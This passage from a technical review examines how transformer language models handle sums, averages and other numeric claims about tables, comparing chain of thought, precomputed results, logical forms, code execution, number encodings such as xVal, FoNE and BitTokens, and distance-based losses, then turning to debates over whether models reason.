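TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. It includes only problems that such a machine can solve with memory proportional to t(n) + log n.

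| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Perhaps slightly more, though Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that benefits |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a finite automaton can recognise, and tasks for simple counter machines |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

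The third row of this table is the most relevant to counting. A counter machine reads one symbol at a time and raises or lowers a stored number, much as a person counts the entries in a column. A transformer can do the same if it writes about one token per item and uses those tokens as its memory. The proof assumes idealised attention and slightly modified layer normalisation, and it shows only that suitable weights exist.

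Feng and colleagues also tested whether models learn such solutions in training. They trained small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks at several levels of difficulty. Three-layer models that learned to write out the steps were nearly perfect at every level. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, and their accuracy fell as the inputs grew. On the bracket task, a model trained on up to 15 operations still did well on 16 to 18. Written steps can therefore make a procedure much easier to learn. This is the more relevant finding for sums and averages, which have not been proved to need written steps. But each number was a single token, so these models never had to assemble 10,200 from its digits.

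### Steps on real tables

In Arai and colleagues' 2025 tests on yearly figures, GPT-4o got half the sums right when it had to give only the answer, whereas o1, which reasons first, got every sum over a whole series right. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing out steps. Ait Hou and colleagues' 2026 study of short lists comes closer, because three models that often miscounted counted almost perfectly when they had to write out the items first.

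Both successes involve items a model can name. When the items were identical, reasoning did not change the median counting capacity. Written steps also preserve reading mistakes. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that when reasoning models cited a wrong cell, they often repeated the error from their own text.

Length also limits written steps. At 20 tokens per row, a running total takes 100 tokens for five matching rows but 10,000 for 500. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro so often exceeded its output limit on the longest inputs in the OOLONG benchmark.

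### Results calculated beforehand

A program can also do the arithmetic before the neural model starts. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried this with basketball results in *Operations Guided Neural Networks for High Fidelity Data-To-Text Generation*. A program applied subtraction and argmax (which finds the row with the highest value) to the numeric columns. The generator, an older recurrent network, received the original table and all the computed values. For each word, a learned gate set how much the network drew on the computed values versus the table's cells.

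For the football table, the results would include 800 as the difference between York and Derby, and the June row as the one with the largest crowd. The generator could then use the 800 without subtracting. The system also learned to sort differences into five overlapping ranges to help the generator choose words. Its headlines used "edge" only for margins below 5 points and "rout" only for margins of 10 or more.

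Nie and colleagues had three people check headlines for 50 games. An ordinary model with a copy mechanism averaged 1.25 correct inferred facts per headline and 0.16 that contradicted the table. The full system averaged 1.27 and 0.02. The share of inferred facts that were wrong fell from about 11 to under 2 per cent, but that is a drop from only roughly eight errors to one across the 50 games. In longer game reports, the share fell from 29 to 6 per cent.

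A simpler version received the results as extra table entries, without the gate or the ranges, and wrote 0.07 contradicted inferred facts per headline. More than half of the improvement therefore came from just having the results. The ordinary model could make basic errors, such as a headline that had the Nets beating the Nets 111 to 111.

Calculating everything in advance works only for a few operations. Five attendance figures have 10 pairwise differences, and 20 have 190. Totals grow much faster because a sentence can total any group of rows, such as all the matches against Leeds. Five rows can form 31 groups, and 20 rows can form more than a million. Nie and colleagues also point out that hardly any of the possible results are worth mentioning. For sums and averages, it makes more sense to choose the claim first and calculate afterwards.

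### Supplying the logical form

For Logic2Text, Chen and colleagues had workers write a description of a table and then answer questions about the operation, rows and columns behind it. The team built a logical form from these answers. The generator received the form along with the table's caption, headings and cells, and had to put the form into words.

The best model that saw only the table wrote factually correct sentences 20.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-2 with logical forms did so 82.4 per cent of the time. Three workers judged each of 500 sentences from GPT-2. Human-written descriptions scored 98.1 per cent on the same check.

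This does not show that GPT-2 had learned to calculate, because the form already holds the answer, as it did in Trigg's execution test. When Chen and colleagues removed the table's cells from the input, BLEU fell only from 31.4 to 30.4. Removing the caption, which often names the subject of the table, lowered it to 21.7. BLEU doesn't measure truth, but the small drop without the cells suggests that GPT-2 took most of the content from the form.

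Even with the answer in the input, many sentences did not express the form correctly. Two graduate students compared 200 of GPT-2's sentences with their forms and accepted 73 per cent. They accepted 92 per cent of the human descriptions, so imperfect forms or strict judging may explain some of the rejections. The gap between 82.4 and 73 per cent suggests that GPT-2 sometimes wrote a true sentence that did not mean what the form specified, although the two figures come from different samples.

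### Separating the form from the values

A logical form supplies both the values and the structure of a claim, and either could account for the improvement. Alonso and Agirre (2023) separated the two in *Automatic Logical Forms Improve Fidelity in Table-to-Text Generation*. They took the values from the human-made forms and gave them to GPT-2 without the structure. In another system, a parser used the same values to build a form, which GPT-2 then put into words.

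The parser first produced a skeleton of functions and then filled in the columns and values, somewhat like coarse-to-fine generation. Grammar rules prevented it from building a form that couldn't run. It proposed several candidates, a program ran each on the table, and the system kept the most probable one that returned true. On the development examples, discarding the false candidates raised the share of forms identical to the human-made ones from 38.9 to 46.5 per cent.

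| What GPT-2 received besides the table | True sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2% |
| The values from the human-made form | 44.9% |
| A form built automatically from those values | 75.0% |
| The human-made form | 82.4% |

The first figure comes from Logic2Text. Volunteers judged the other three systems on 90 tables each. Alonso and Agirre discarded sentences on which the judges disagreed, and the percentages are consistent with samples of only 64 to 74 sentences. The 30-point gain from the automatic form is too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap between the automatic and human-made forms could be.

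The most surprising result is in the second row of the table, where GPT-2 often had the right number in its input and still wrote a false sentence. About 21 per cent of the supplied values were calculated results, such as an average attendance of 52,500 for the games that an American football team won. A model that receives 10,000 for the football matches has to treat it as the average of all five, and not write the false sentence "The Derby match drew 10,000 spectators".

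Alonso and Agirre call supplying the values "content selection" and credit it with 24 points. That figure combines the effects of choosing cells and calculating results. Without any supplied values, the parser matched only 4.9 per cent of the human-made forms. Cell values alone raised this to 27.3 per cent, and adding the calculated results raised it to 39.3 per cent. A practical system would have to find all these values itself, which Alonso and Agirre left to later work.

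### A form as a chain of thought

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LogToP*, objected that giving the model a finished form amounted to "leaking the answer". In their method, the model first writes the form itself, as a tree of functions and cells, and then writes the sentence. The prompt includes five worked examples of the same operation, chosen for similarity to the new case. The input still helps the model considerably by specifying the type of operation and highlighting the relevant cells or columns.

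In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the model writes the sentence directly from the tree, and no program runs the tree. The tree is therefore a chain of thought in a formal notation. It can determine the operation and the rows before the sentence begins, but the model still does any arithmetic itself. The table gives the scores without the tree, then with it.

| Model | Logic2Text, SP-Acc | Logic2Text, NLI-Acc | LogicNLG, SP-Acc | LogicNLG, NLI-Acc |
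|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.8 → 54.8 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 38.2 → 53.7 | 70.9 → 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.4 → 53.3 | 81.4 → 89.5 | 40.8 → 52.7 | 71.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.8 → 54.6 | 90.4 → 94.3 | 34.7 → 46.8 | 76.5 → 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 → 44.5 | 80.7 → 79.4 | 41.8 → 45.2 | 65.1 → 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9 → 52.7 | 85.7 → 87.3 | 40.1 → 48.8 | 63.2 → 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on tables | 47.1 → 51.8 | 84.1 → 87.1 | 46.2 → 51.0 | 55.5 → 68.6 |

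Lin and colleagues report results for each model with and without the tree, so different training can't explain the gains. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with the tree on Logic2Text, which they attribute to errors in the trees it wrote. A written plan helps only if the model can write a correct one. After further training on table tasks, the same model scored higher with the tree on both datasets.

Some of the increase in SP-Acc may come from wording rather than accuracy, because a sentence that closely follows a logical form is probably easier for the SP-Acc parser to turn back into a program. NLI-Acc, which doesn't use programs, also rose, but mostly by less.

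In a small human check of 50 examples per dataset, the specially trained Llama's trees matched the reference in 42 per cent of cases on Logic2Text and 18 per cent on LogicNLG. The tree made the model more likely to write the intended claim, raising the share of sentences with the same meaning as the reference from 26 to 42 per cent on Logic2Text and from 6 to 20 per cent on LogicNLG. Sentences that differed in meaning from the reference were not necessarily wrong, because a different claim about the same table may be equally true.

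### Code that runs

Methods such as Program of Thoughts and PAL, which Lin and colleagues review, take the calculation away from the language model. The model writes a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. For the average attendance, one line of Python is enough:

`matches["attendance"].mean()`

The interpreter returns 10,000 and the system inserts it into the model's input. The model then only has to copy it into a sentence. The same line of code works for 500 matches, without a longer chain of thought or a greater risk of losing a carry. For "only", a program can select the rows with crowds below 9,000, check that there is exactly one and return the opponent's name.

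A code tool builds this exchange into a chat system or agent. The model can run a program, read the result or an error message, and write another program if needed. Loading the table from a file is safer than having the model retype it into the program, because retyping can introduce the copying errors that the program is meant to avoid.

Code makes other mistakes possible. If the attendances are still text, with commas, Python compares them as strings and returns 9,800 as the largest. If the table ends with a row for the total, a program that doesn't exclude that row returns 100,000 as the sum of the five attendances and, because it counts six rows, 16,667 as their average. Neither mistake produces an error message, and the result looks like any other number.

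A program can also get an operator wrong, as some of the checking programs in Eida and colleagues' 2026 study did, and the interpreter will then apply the wrong rule exactly as written. Those programs' verdicts matched people's in 91.2 per cent of cases, but they checked finished claims, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would write the right program for a new sentence.

Code alone is not enough to aggregate over a collection of texts. To count spam messages, for example, a person or a model has to read each message, because no column records whether it is spam. With recursive calls, a program divides the messages into small batches, calls a language model on each batch and adds up the labels, so no single call has to keep track of thousands of messages. If the model mislabels one message in 1,000, a count over 2,000 messages will typically be off by at most two.

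The OOLONG results suggest that this division of work should help, since most of the difficulty in those tests came from finding and combining the entries, and code can do much of that. However, the tests did not measure recursive calls. Each further call adds time, and an unclear instruction can produce the same labelling error in every batch.

### Operation, rows and wording

A program can calculate an average perfectly, but the language model still has to decide that the sentence needs an average. Models can misidentify the operation behind a sentence even when given the finished sentence. In Trigg's 2026 tests, the larger models named the operation correctly 76 per cent of the time, though the prompt may account for some of the errors.

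To examine their parser's choices more closely, Alonso and Agirre compared its forms with the human-made ones, reading from left to right, and recorded the first difference in each pair.

| Part of the form | Share of first differences | Share of all parts in human-made forms | Typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 38% | 13% | "Greater" and "less", or "all" and "most" |
| Column | 25% | 19% | A different column |
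| Single row, by highest or lowest value | 16% | 2% | A different row |
| Group of rows | 11% | 20% | Filters for "greater" and "less" |
| Numeric operation | 5% | 3% | Sum and average |

This method overstates the comparison's share of the differences, because the comparison comes first in the form and the count stops at the first difference. A difference is also not necessarily an error. Alonso and Agirre examined forms that differed from the human-made ones but had led to true sentences, and found that all of them were correct. Even so, the choice of a single row accounts for 16 per cent of the differences but only 2 per cent of the parts. Wrong rows were also the most common kind of error in Trigg's much newer models.

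A correct form can still lead to a false sentence. Alonso and Agirre examined a sample of the errors GPT-2 made when writing sentences from human-made forms. In 40 per cent of them, it misstated a comparison, for example by writing "smaller" for "larger" or leaving out "roughly" or "most". Another 33 per cent left out part of the form, and 27 per cent involved misspellings or other faulty wording, such as "foulisco" for "francisco". GPT-2 failed on about 18 per cent of all the forms, so if the sample was typical, the three kinds of error affected roughly 7, 6 and 5 sentences in every 100, respectively.

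A missing condition is especially easy to overlook. In Alonso and Agirre's example, the average of 52,500 applies only to the games the team won. If a generator drops the word "winning", the number is still calculated correctly, but the sentence is false because the average over all five games in the table is 49,940. GPT-2 is an old model, but Gemma 3 27B also left out conditions when it put counts into words in Trigg's study.

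The sign of a difference causes similar trouble. In Trigg's earlier experiments, language models explained a drone's movements from numerical records and mishandled negative changes even when the explanation read well. In the football table, subtracting York's attendance from Derby's gives −800, which the model has to express as "800 fewer". A program that returns "fewer" along with the number would leave less room for this mistake.

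Running the logical form before writing the sentence catches false claims, but not errors introduced later in the wording. Checking the finished sentence requires a verifier, which can misread it.

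## Building numeric skill into the model

Developers can try to make the network itself better with numbers instead of handing calculations to a program. They can change the examples it learns from, the way it receives numbers, or the penalty for a wrong prediction. Several of these changes greatly improve arithmetic in small models, but there is much less evidence that they help models write true sentences about tables.

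### Generated sums and stories

Arithmetic examples are easy to produce in bulk because a program can compute every answer. *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* (Geva, Gupta and Berant, 2020) uses such examples to train GenBERT, an encoder-decoder that starts from BERT's weights and writes numbers one digit at a time.

The training data included a million generated bare calculations, such as adding and subtracting up to four numbers or finding the largest or the average of a short list. It also included 2.5 million questions about artificial passages. In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families. The question is how many more Japanese families than Polish families there were (47). Ordinary fill-in-the-blank text was mixed in so that the model would keep its language skills.

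They then trained and tested GenBERT on DROP, a dataset whose questions about passages often require counting, adding or subtracting. The F1 scores below give partial credit for answers that partly match the right one.

| Artificial examples used before DROP | All questions | Questions with a numeric answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 42.3 |
| Calculations | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| Passages | 67.8 | 69.2 |
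| Both | 72.3 | 75.2 |

GenBERT scored as well as BERT on SQuAD, a reading test that needs no arithmetic. A version trained on calculations but not on ordinary text scored about 3 points lower.

The gains did not extend far beyond the artificial examples. On three collections of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 1–2 per cent to 22–28 per cent, but GenBERT failed completely on problems with more than three numbers. Geva and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers on DROP and found that 43 of the questions needed either a non-numerical skill or a numerical one that the artificial data did not cover, such as sorting.

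Even the gains on DROP may overstate the model's general numeric skill. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) points out that the artificial passages had the same subjects as DROP (American football and history) and similar vocabulary and number ranges. The passages also shared their structure with the word problems. This criticism applies less to the bare calculations, which contained no passages and still raised the DROP score by 19 points.

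### Table programs as training data

TAPEX, the model behind one of the verifiers, learned from database queries. Its training input was a table and a query in SQL, the standard database language. For the football matches, such a query might be:

`SELECT AVG(attendance) FROM matches`

The target output is 10,000. Developers can calculate it with a database query when they prepare the training data, but the model has to produce it without running the query.

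A model that describes a table has no query specifying what to calculate, so it has to find its own claim. Liu and colleagues therefore trained PLoG to write a complete logical form from a table alone. A program created the training examples by filling in 35 templates, starting with the innermost operation. For example, it might choose the attendance column and a threshold of 10,000, run `filter_greater` to get three rows, run `count` to get 3, and put that 3 into the finished form. Each step uses the actual result of the one before, so the form is always true.

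This produced about 427,000 training forms from the LogicNLG tables, 15 times the number of human-written training sentences. PLoG then trained on the human-written sentences and no longer needed logical forms. However, Liu and colleagues considered sums, averages and rankings so hard for language models that they calculated them beforehand and added them to the input. PLoG's scores are therefore poor evidence that it learned to add.

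*ReasTAP* (2022) used artificial questions in ordinary language instead of SQL. According to Trigg, it used 4 million question-answer pairs built from templates for different reasoning skills. Trigg collected the LogicNLG scores below from the original papers.

| System | Approach | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, medium | Template first | 45.3 | 76.4 |
| PLoG (BART-large) | Practice with logical forms | 50.5 | 88.9 |
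| ReasTAP (BART-large) | Practice with artificial questions | 54.8 | 89.2 |
| SORTIE (BART-large) | Programs fill the blanks in a template | 57.8 | 89.3 |

The first row uses GPT-2 rather than BART, so it is not a clean baseline. *ReasTAP* reports gains of 4.0 points on SP-Acc and 3.6 on NLI-Acc over earlier results. Its gains on other table tasks were smaller, at 1.4 points for questions about Wikipedia tables and 0.7 for checking TabFact statements.

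SORTIE, which runs programs to obtain the values in its sentences, scored at least as well as ReasTAP without large-scale training on reasoning. Its training took about 5 hours on eight GPUs, while ReasTAP's extra training took 34 hours on eight GPUs of a different type.

Larger general models soon outperformed models given this kind of specialised training. In another comparison by Trigg, GPT-4 scored 91.8 on TAPAS-Acc with no worked examples in its prompt, while PLoG's best score was 76.0. The two scores come from different papers, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may have included similar exercises.

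### Cutting numbers into digits

GenBERT did not learn the artificial calculations when Geva and colleagues replaced its digit-by-digit tokeniser with BERT's ordinary one. With separate digits, a model has to learn the values of only ten number tokens and how their positions change those values.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured the effect in small models with 117 million parameters, trained from scratch on text and several numerical tasks using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Their main score is roughly the share of those 15 digits that a model gets right before its first mistake.

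Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens, rather than tokens of up to three digits, raised this score from 0.45 to 0.89 for multiplication and from 0.52 to 0.68 for division, but only from 0.95 to 0.97 for addition. It also made sequences longer. The average addition problem and its answer took 49 tokens instead of 31.

Right-to-left tokenisation keeps the longer tokens but groups digits starting from the units. It splits 9800 into 9 and 800, and 10200 into 10 and 200, so the model can add tokens with the same place value. Writing the numbers with commas has the same effect with Llama 3's tokeniser.

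Another change is to have the model write the answer backwards. For 9,800 + 10,200, it would write 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 2, working out each carry before the digit that depends on it. Kreitner and colleagues conclude from earlier work that changing the order or format of digits helps but does not make arithmetic perfect.

### Numbers as scaled vectors

Even with single digits, the network has to assemble each number from several tokens. Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, avoided this by giving all numbers the same token and multiplying its vector by the number's value. If the vector is v and attendance is measured in tens of thousands, Derby becomes 1.02v and Hull 0.70v. Equal attention to the five attendances would then give their average directly:

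(0.98v + 1.02v + 0.70v + 1.20v + 1.10v) / 5 = 1.00v

A transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors, which can blur differences in their length. Inputs therefore have to stay between −5 and 5, and Kreitner and colleagues argue that this severely limits the range and precision of the numbers.

xVal outputs numbers through a separate component that produces a single value, and training minimises the squared difference from the correct one. The model can therefore produce values absent from its training data. Golkar and colleagues tested this with simulated planets: they had models predict the size of an orbit when the true value fell in a gap in the training data. The mean squared error was 0.00016 for xVal and 0.0041 for the best of four text encodings. With most of the text encodings, models predicted only values that appeared in the training data.

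On temperature forecasts, xVal was about as accurate as the best text encoding but took 9 hours to train instead of 19. No encoding predicted a planet's mass well, and xVal did worse than some of the others. Golkar and colleagues suspect that the data left the mass very uncertain, in which case a single output value can't represent several plausible answers.

These tests measure estimation, where a small error matters little. xVal is almost useless for exact arithmetic. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that xVal's rounded answers were right for 0.4 per cent of decimal additions and none of the multiplications.

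### A Fourier embedding by hand

FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding) also gives each number one token but preserves its digits. It builds on the 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that pretrained models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns. They also found that models trained from scratch were worse at addition, and that giving these models just the pretrained number vectors solved the problem. FoNE calculates such vectors by formula, so the model does not have to learn them.

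For each period T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the embedding contains the cosine and sine that give the number's position on a circle with T steps. The table shows the calculation for Derby's attendance, 10,200.

| Period T | Remainder of 10,200 after division by T | Fraction of a turn | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
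| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.992 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 0.102 | 0.802 | 0.598 |

These ten values identify the number. For instance, the remainder is 200 for period 1,000 and 0 for period 100, so the hundreds digit is 2. The system adds the values to the vector of a general number token. For output, the model produces two values for every digit in one pass, and the system chooses the digit whose point on the circle is closest to each pair.

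Adding numbers corresponds to adding turns. On the circle with period 100,000, the March attendance of 9,800 is at 0.098 of a turn and Derby's is at 0.102. They add up to 0.2 of a turn, or 20,000. On the circle with period 1,000, their positions are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to a full turn, so the last three digits of the sum are zeros. Combining the embeddings this way needs no separate carrying step.

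Zhou and colleagues trained models with the Llama 3.2 design from scratch and measured the percentage of exact answers.

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| One digit per token | 99.9 | 99.7 | 81.2 |
| Up to three digits per token | 97.9 | 91.7 | 8.1 |
| xVal | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

Models that encoded numbers one digit at a time were already nearly perfect at addition, so FoNE's main advantage there was that it needed less training data. It took 6,400 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, while the ordinary encodings needed 409,600.

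The team split longer numbers into groups of five digits and encoded each group separately. An eight-layer model trained on 60-digit addition averaged 97.4 per cent accuracy. To test lengths beyond the training data, they combined FoNE with Abacus, which encodes the position of each digit. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits added numbers of up to 50 digits more accurately with both than with Abacus alone.

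### A comparison on harder numbers

FoNE did much worse when Kreitner and colleagues tested it on numbers that ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. They compared it with their own encoding, BitTokens, which uses the 64 binary digits that computers commonly use to store a decimal number. These digits record the sign, a power of two and a multiplier. For example, 10,200 is about 1.245 × 2¹³. For each number x, the encoding also includes the binary digits of 1/x, which helps with division.

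The scores below run from 0 to 1. The first row gives the share of exact answers, and the other rows give the score based on correct digits.

| Task | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.859 | 0.999 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.092 | 0.809 | 0.989 |
| Multiplication | 0.450 | 0.893 | 0.094 | 0.300 | 0.991 |
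| Division | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.093 | 0.275 | 0.989 |
| Average, trained separately | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.534 |

Kreitner and colleagues had predicted that FoNE would score low on multiplication. The turns that represent two numbers cannot be combined in any simple way to give the turn for the numbers' product, so the network has to recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into a turn.

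The last row matters most for table descriptions. BitTokens scored far below the ordinary tokenisers, even though the lists contained only two to five numbers. Kreitner and colleagues explain that a model gets one pass per token, so it has several passes to work out an answer written in several tokens but only one for a single-token answer. A compact encoding saves time partly by removing steps the model could have used to calculate. The result is more credible because it counts against the researchers' own method.

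BitTokens also depended heavily on the training procedure. Its multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385 when the training problems no longer progressed from easy to hard. In a model trained only on division, leaving out 1/x lowered the score from 0.995 to 0.351. The team had to train the models on each operation they tested, so the results don't show that a better encoding helps with unseen operations. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) notes that FoNE and BitTokens encode numbers but do not train any operations on the encodings.

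### Penalising a number by its distance

Ordinary training uses cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability went to a nearby number or a distant one.

Number Token Loss, introduced in 2025, adds a penalty for distance. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions. Suppose a model is writing Hull's attendance, 7,000, one digit at a time, so the first digit should be 7. If pⱼ is the probability of digit j, the two penalties are:

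- Squared error: (7 − Σ pⱼ j)²
- Wasserstein distance: Σ pⱼ |7 − j|

| Prediction for the first digit | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for 7, 40% for 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 60% for 7, 40% for 1 | 0.51 | 5.76 | 2.4 |
| 50% for 6, 50% for 8 | Infinite | 0 | 1.0 |

Cross-entropy is the same for the first two predictions, while both new penalties are lower for the first. For the third prediction, the squared-error penalty is zero because the average of 6 and 8 is 7, even though the model gave the correct digit zero probability. The Wasserstein penalty avoids this flaw. In practice, cross-entropy remains part of the loss.

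Both versions measure distance within a single token. With one digit per token, they give an error of 1 the same penalty in the first digit of 10,200, where it changes the attendance by 10,000, as in the last digit, where it changes it by one spectator. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) instead compares the predicted probabilities of all numeric tokens with the target, taking the tokens' numeric values into account, but it still works on one token at a time.

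A distance penalty can reduce the size of a model's numeric errors without making more of its sentences true. If the average is 10,000, a model that writes 10,200 instead of 12,000 is much closer, but either number makes the sentence false. A distance penalty therefore suits forecasts and estimates better than exact claims about a table.

BitTokens also shows that exact arithmetic does not require such a penalty. Its loss scores each binary digit separately. If the target is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) has four wrong digits and an answer of 3 (0011) has one, so training penalises 8 more even though it is closer to 7. The model still learned to add, multiply and divide almost perfectly.

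### From arithmetic to table descriptions

Better arithmetic can correct a wrong total, but it doesn't help when the model adds up the wrong rows, and choosing wrong rows was among the most common errors in Trigg's tests of recent models. It also can't restore a condition that the model drops when it writes the sentence.

The studies of xVal, FoNE and BitTokens did not test descriptions of tables. Zhou and colleagues came closest by counting the tokens needed for the numbers in Wikipedia tables. FoNE needed an average of 149 tokens per table, compared with 330 when each digit was its own token. This would leave room for longer tables, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether a model described the tables more accurately. Kreitner and colleagues leave open how BitTokens would interact with text in word problems.

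GenBERT's results on DROP are still good evidence that training on bare calculations can help a model answer questions about text. PLoG and ReasTAP provide more direct evidence for table descriptions, but only in the form of verifier scores, which do not separate sums and averages from easier operations.

Some large models have adopted the simplest of these changes, giving each digit its own token. Kreitner and colleagues report that only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash do this among the eight models they tested. They place Qwen3 among the models with longer number tokens, but Wen and colleagues report that the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tokenisers also separate every digit. Some developers also train on much more mathematics, code and synthetic logic data than others, although this training is broader than GenBERT's targeted exercises.

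There is no comparable evidence that large general models use xVal, FoNE or BitTokens. Zhou and colleagues described adding FoNE to pretrained models as future work, and Kreitner and colleagues say that BitTokens still needs reliable ways to recognise numbers in text and choose the right output format. *DEL* (2026), which proposes another number-aware loss, reports that the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families are trained with the standard loss. Companies do not publish every detail of their training, so some may use these methods privately.

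### Built-in skill or a program

The main argument for built-in skill is speed. Kreitner and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the averages of short lists of numbers and told it not to use a calculator. With minimal reasoning, it got 33 per cent exactly right, compared with 99 per cent when asked for the largest or smallest number. Maximum reasoning raised its accuracy on averages to 74 per cent, but the average response grew from 20 tokens to about 3,600. Although the numbers were much longer than football attendances and GPT-5 dates from 2025, writing out simple arithmetic clearly slows a model down.

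A built-in calculation can also supply intermediate results within a single pass. Geva and colleagues give the example of a question about which player had 45 total yards. The model must add up each player's yards before choosing a name, so a calculator that only returns the final number is not enough. This argument is weaker now that models can write whole programs. For the football table, a short program can add up the attendances for each opponent, find the total of 21,800 and return "Leeds".

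A program is usually better for exact claims. It needs no new training to compute an operation such as the standard deviation, while none of the encodings in Kreitner and colleagues' study scored above 0.42 on that operation. Trigg recommends explicit programs where people need to check each step, and skill built into the model where fast, simple use matters more or where there are no tools or annotated examples for logical forms.

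Even when a program does the arithmetic, a model benefits from a rough sense of size. If the program counts the table's total row as a sixth match, it returns an average attendance of 16,667. A model could reject that figure without calculating the right one, because the average can't be higher than the largest crowd, which was 12,000.

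## What the failures show about reasoning

A wrong total can have several causes. The model may have learned only what totals usually look like, or it may have had too little computation to add the column. It may have worked out the right number and then written a different one, or it may have added the wrong rows correctly. Researchers have drawn conclusions about reasoning from each explanation. The explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can help decide between them.

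### Surface patterns

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most general argument, that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text is about. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them asks how to fight off an attacking bear with sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected any of those words with things.

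Bender and Koller applied this to arithmetic too. They had GPT-2 continue the words "Three plus five equals", which it did badly, and argued that any model trained purely on text would fail. That prediction was wrong. GPT-J and Pythia, which learned only by predicting text, solved about 80 per cent of all sums of two numbers below 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests. The claim about meaning itself is harder to test, because Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what a speaker intends, which no score on a table measures.

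In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues expected models trained to predict text to do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

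Some counting errors fit this account. Dai and Fan found that when a model's count was far off, its answer tended to be a round number. A model with this bias would be more likely to write an average of 10,000 than 9,937. The account would lose its support if accuracy stopped depending on how common the answer is. When McCoy's team later tested o1, it did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how common the answer was.

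Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that models solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of calculations from their training, without learning the general procedure. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. The small models that Kreitner and colleagues trained in 2025 are partial evidence against this view. Some multiplied numbers with up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly, and there are far too many such products to memorise. But their training covered numbers of the same length. A better test would be whether a model can multiply numbers much longer than any it trained on.

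*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In the football club example, such a clause might be that 300 of the Hull spectators wore scarves, which doesn't change the total attendance. The variation in accuracy supports the surface-pattern explanation, but less strongly than stable accuracy would have counted against it, because a model can have a general method and still fail to pick out the relevant facts.

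"Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 term for models that supposedly just string words together by probability. The most striking reply came in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) used the term ironically, though many readers on social media took it as a serious insult to the models.

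No published proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed for the model to copy. Dziri's weaker claim, that models recombine learned pieces, could still be true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But if a model can prove the Riemann Hypothesis by recombining learned pieces, being restricted to recombination does not limit its reasoning much.

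### One pass and the whole system

Hahn, Merrill and Sabharwal, and others have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Experiments can't refute these proofs, but they can show whether the limits matter for a real task. If the single pass is holding a model back, having it write out intermediate steps should help.

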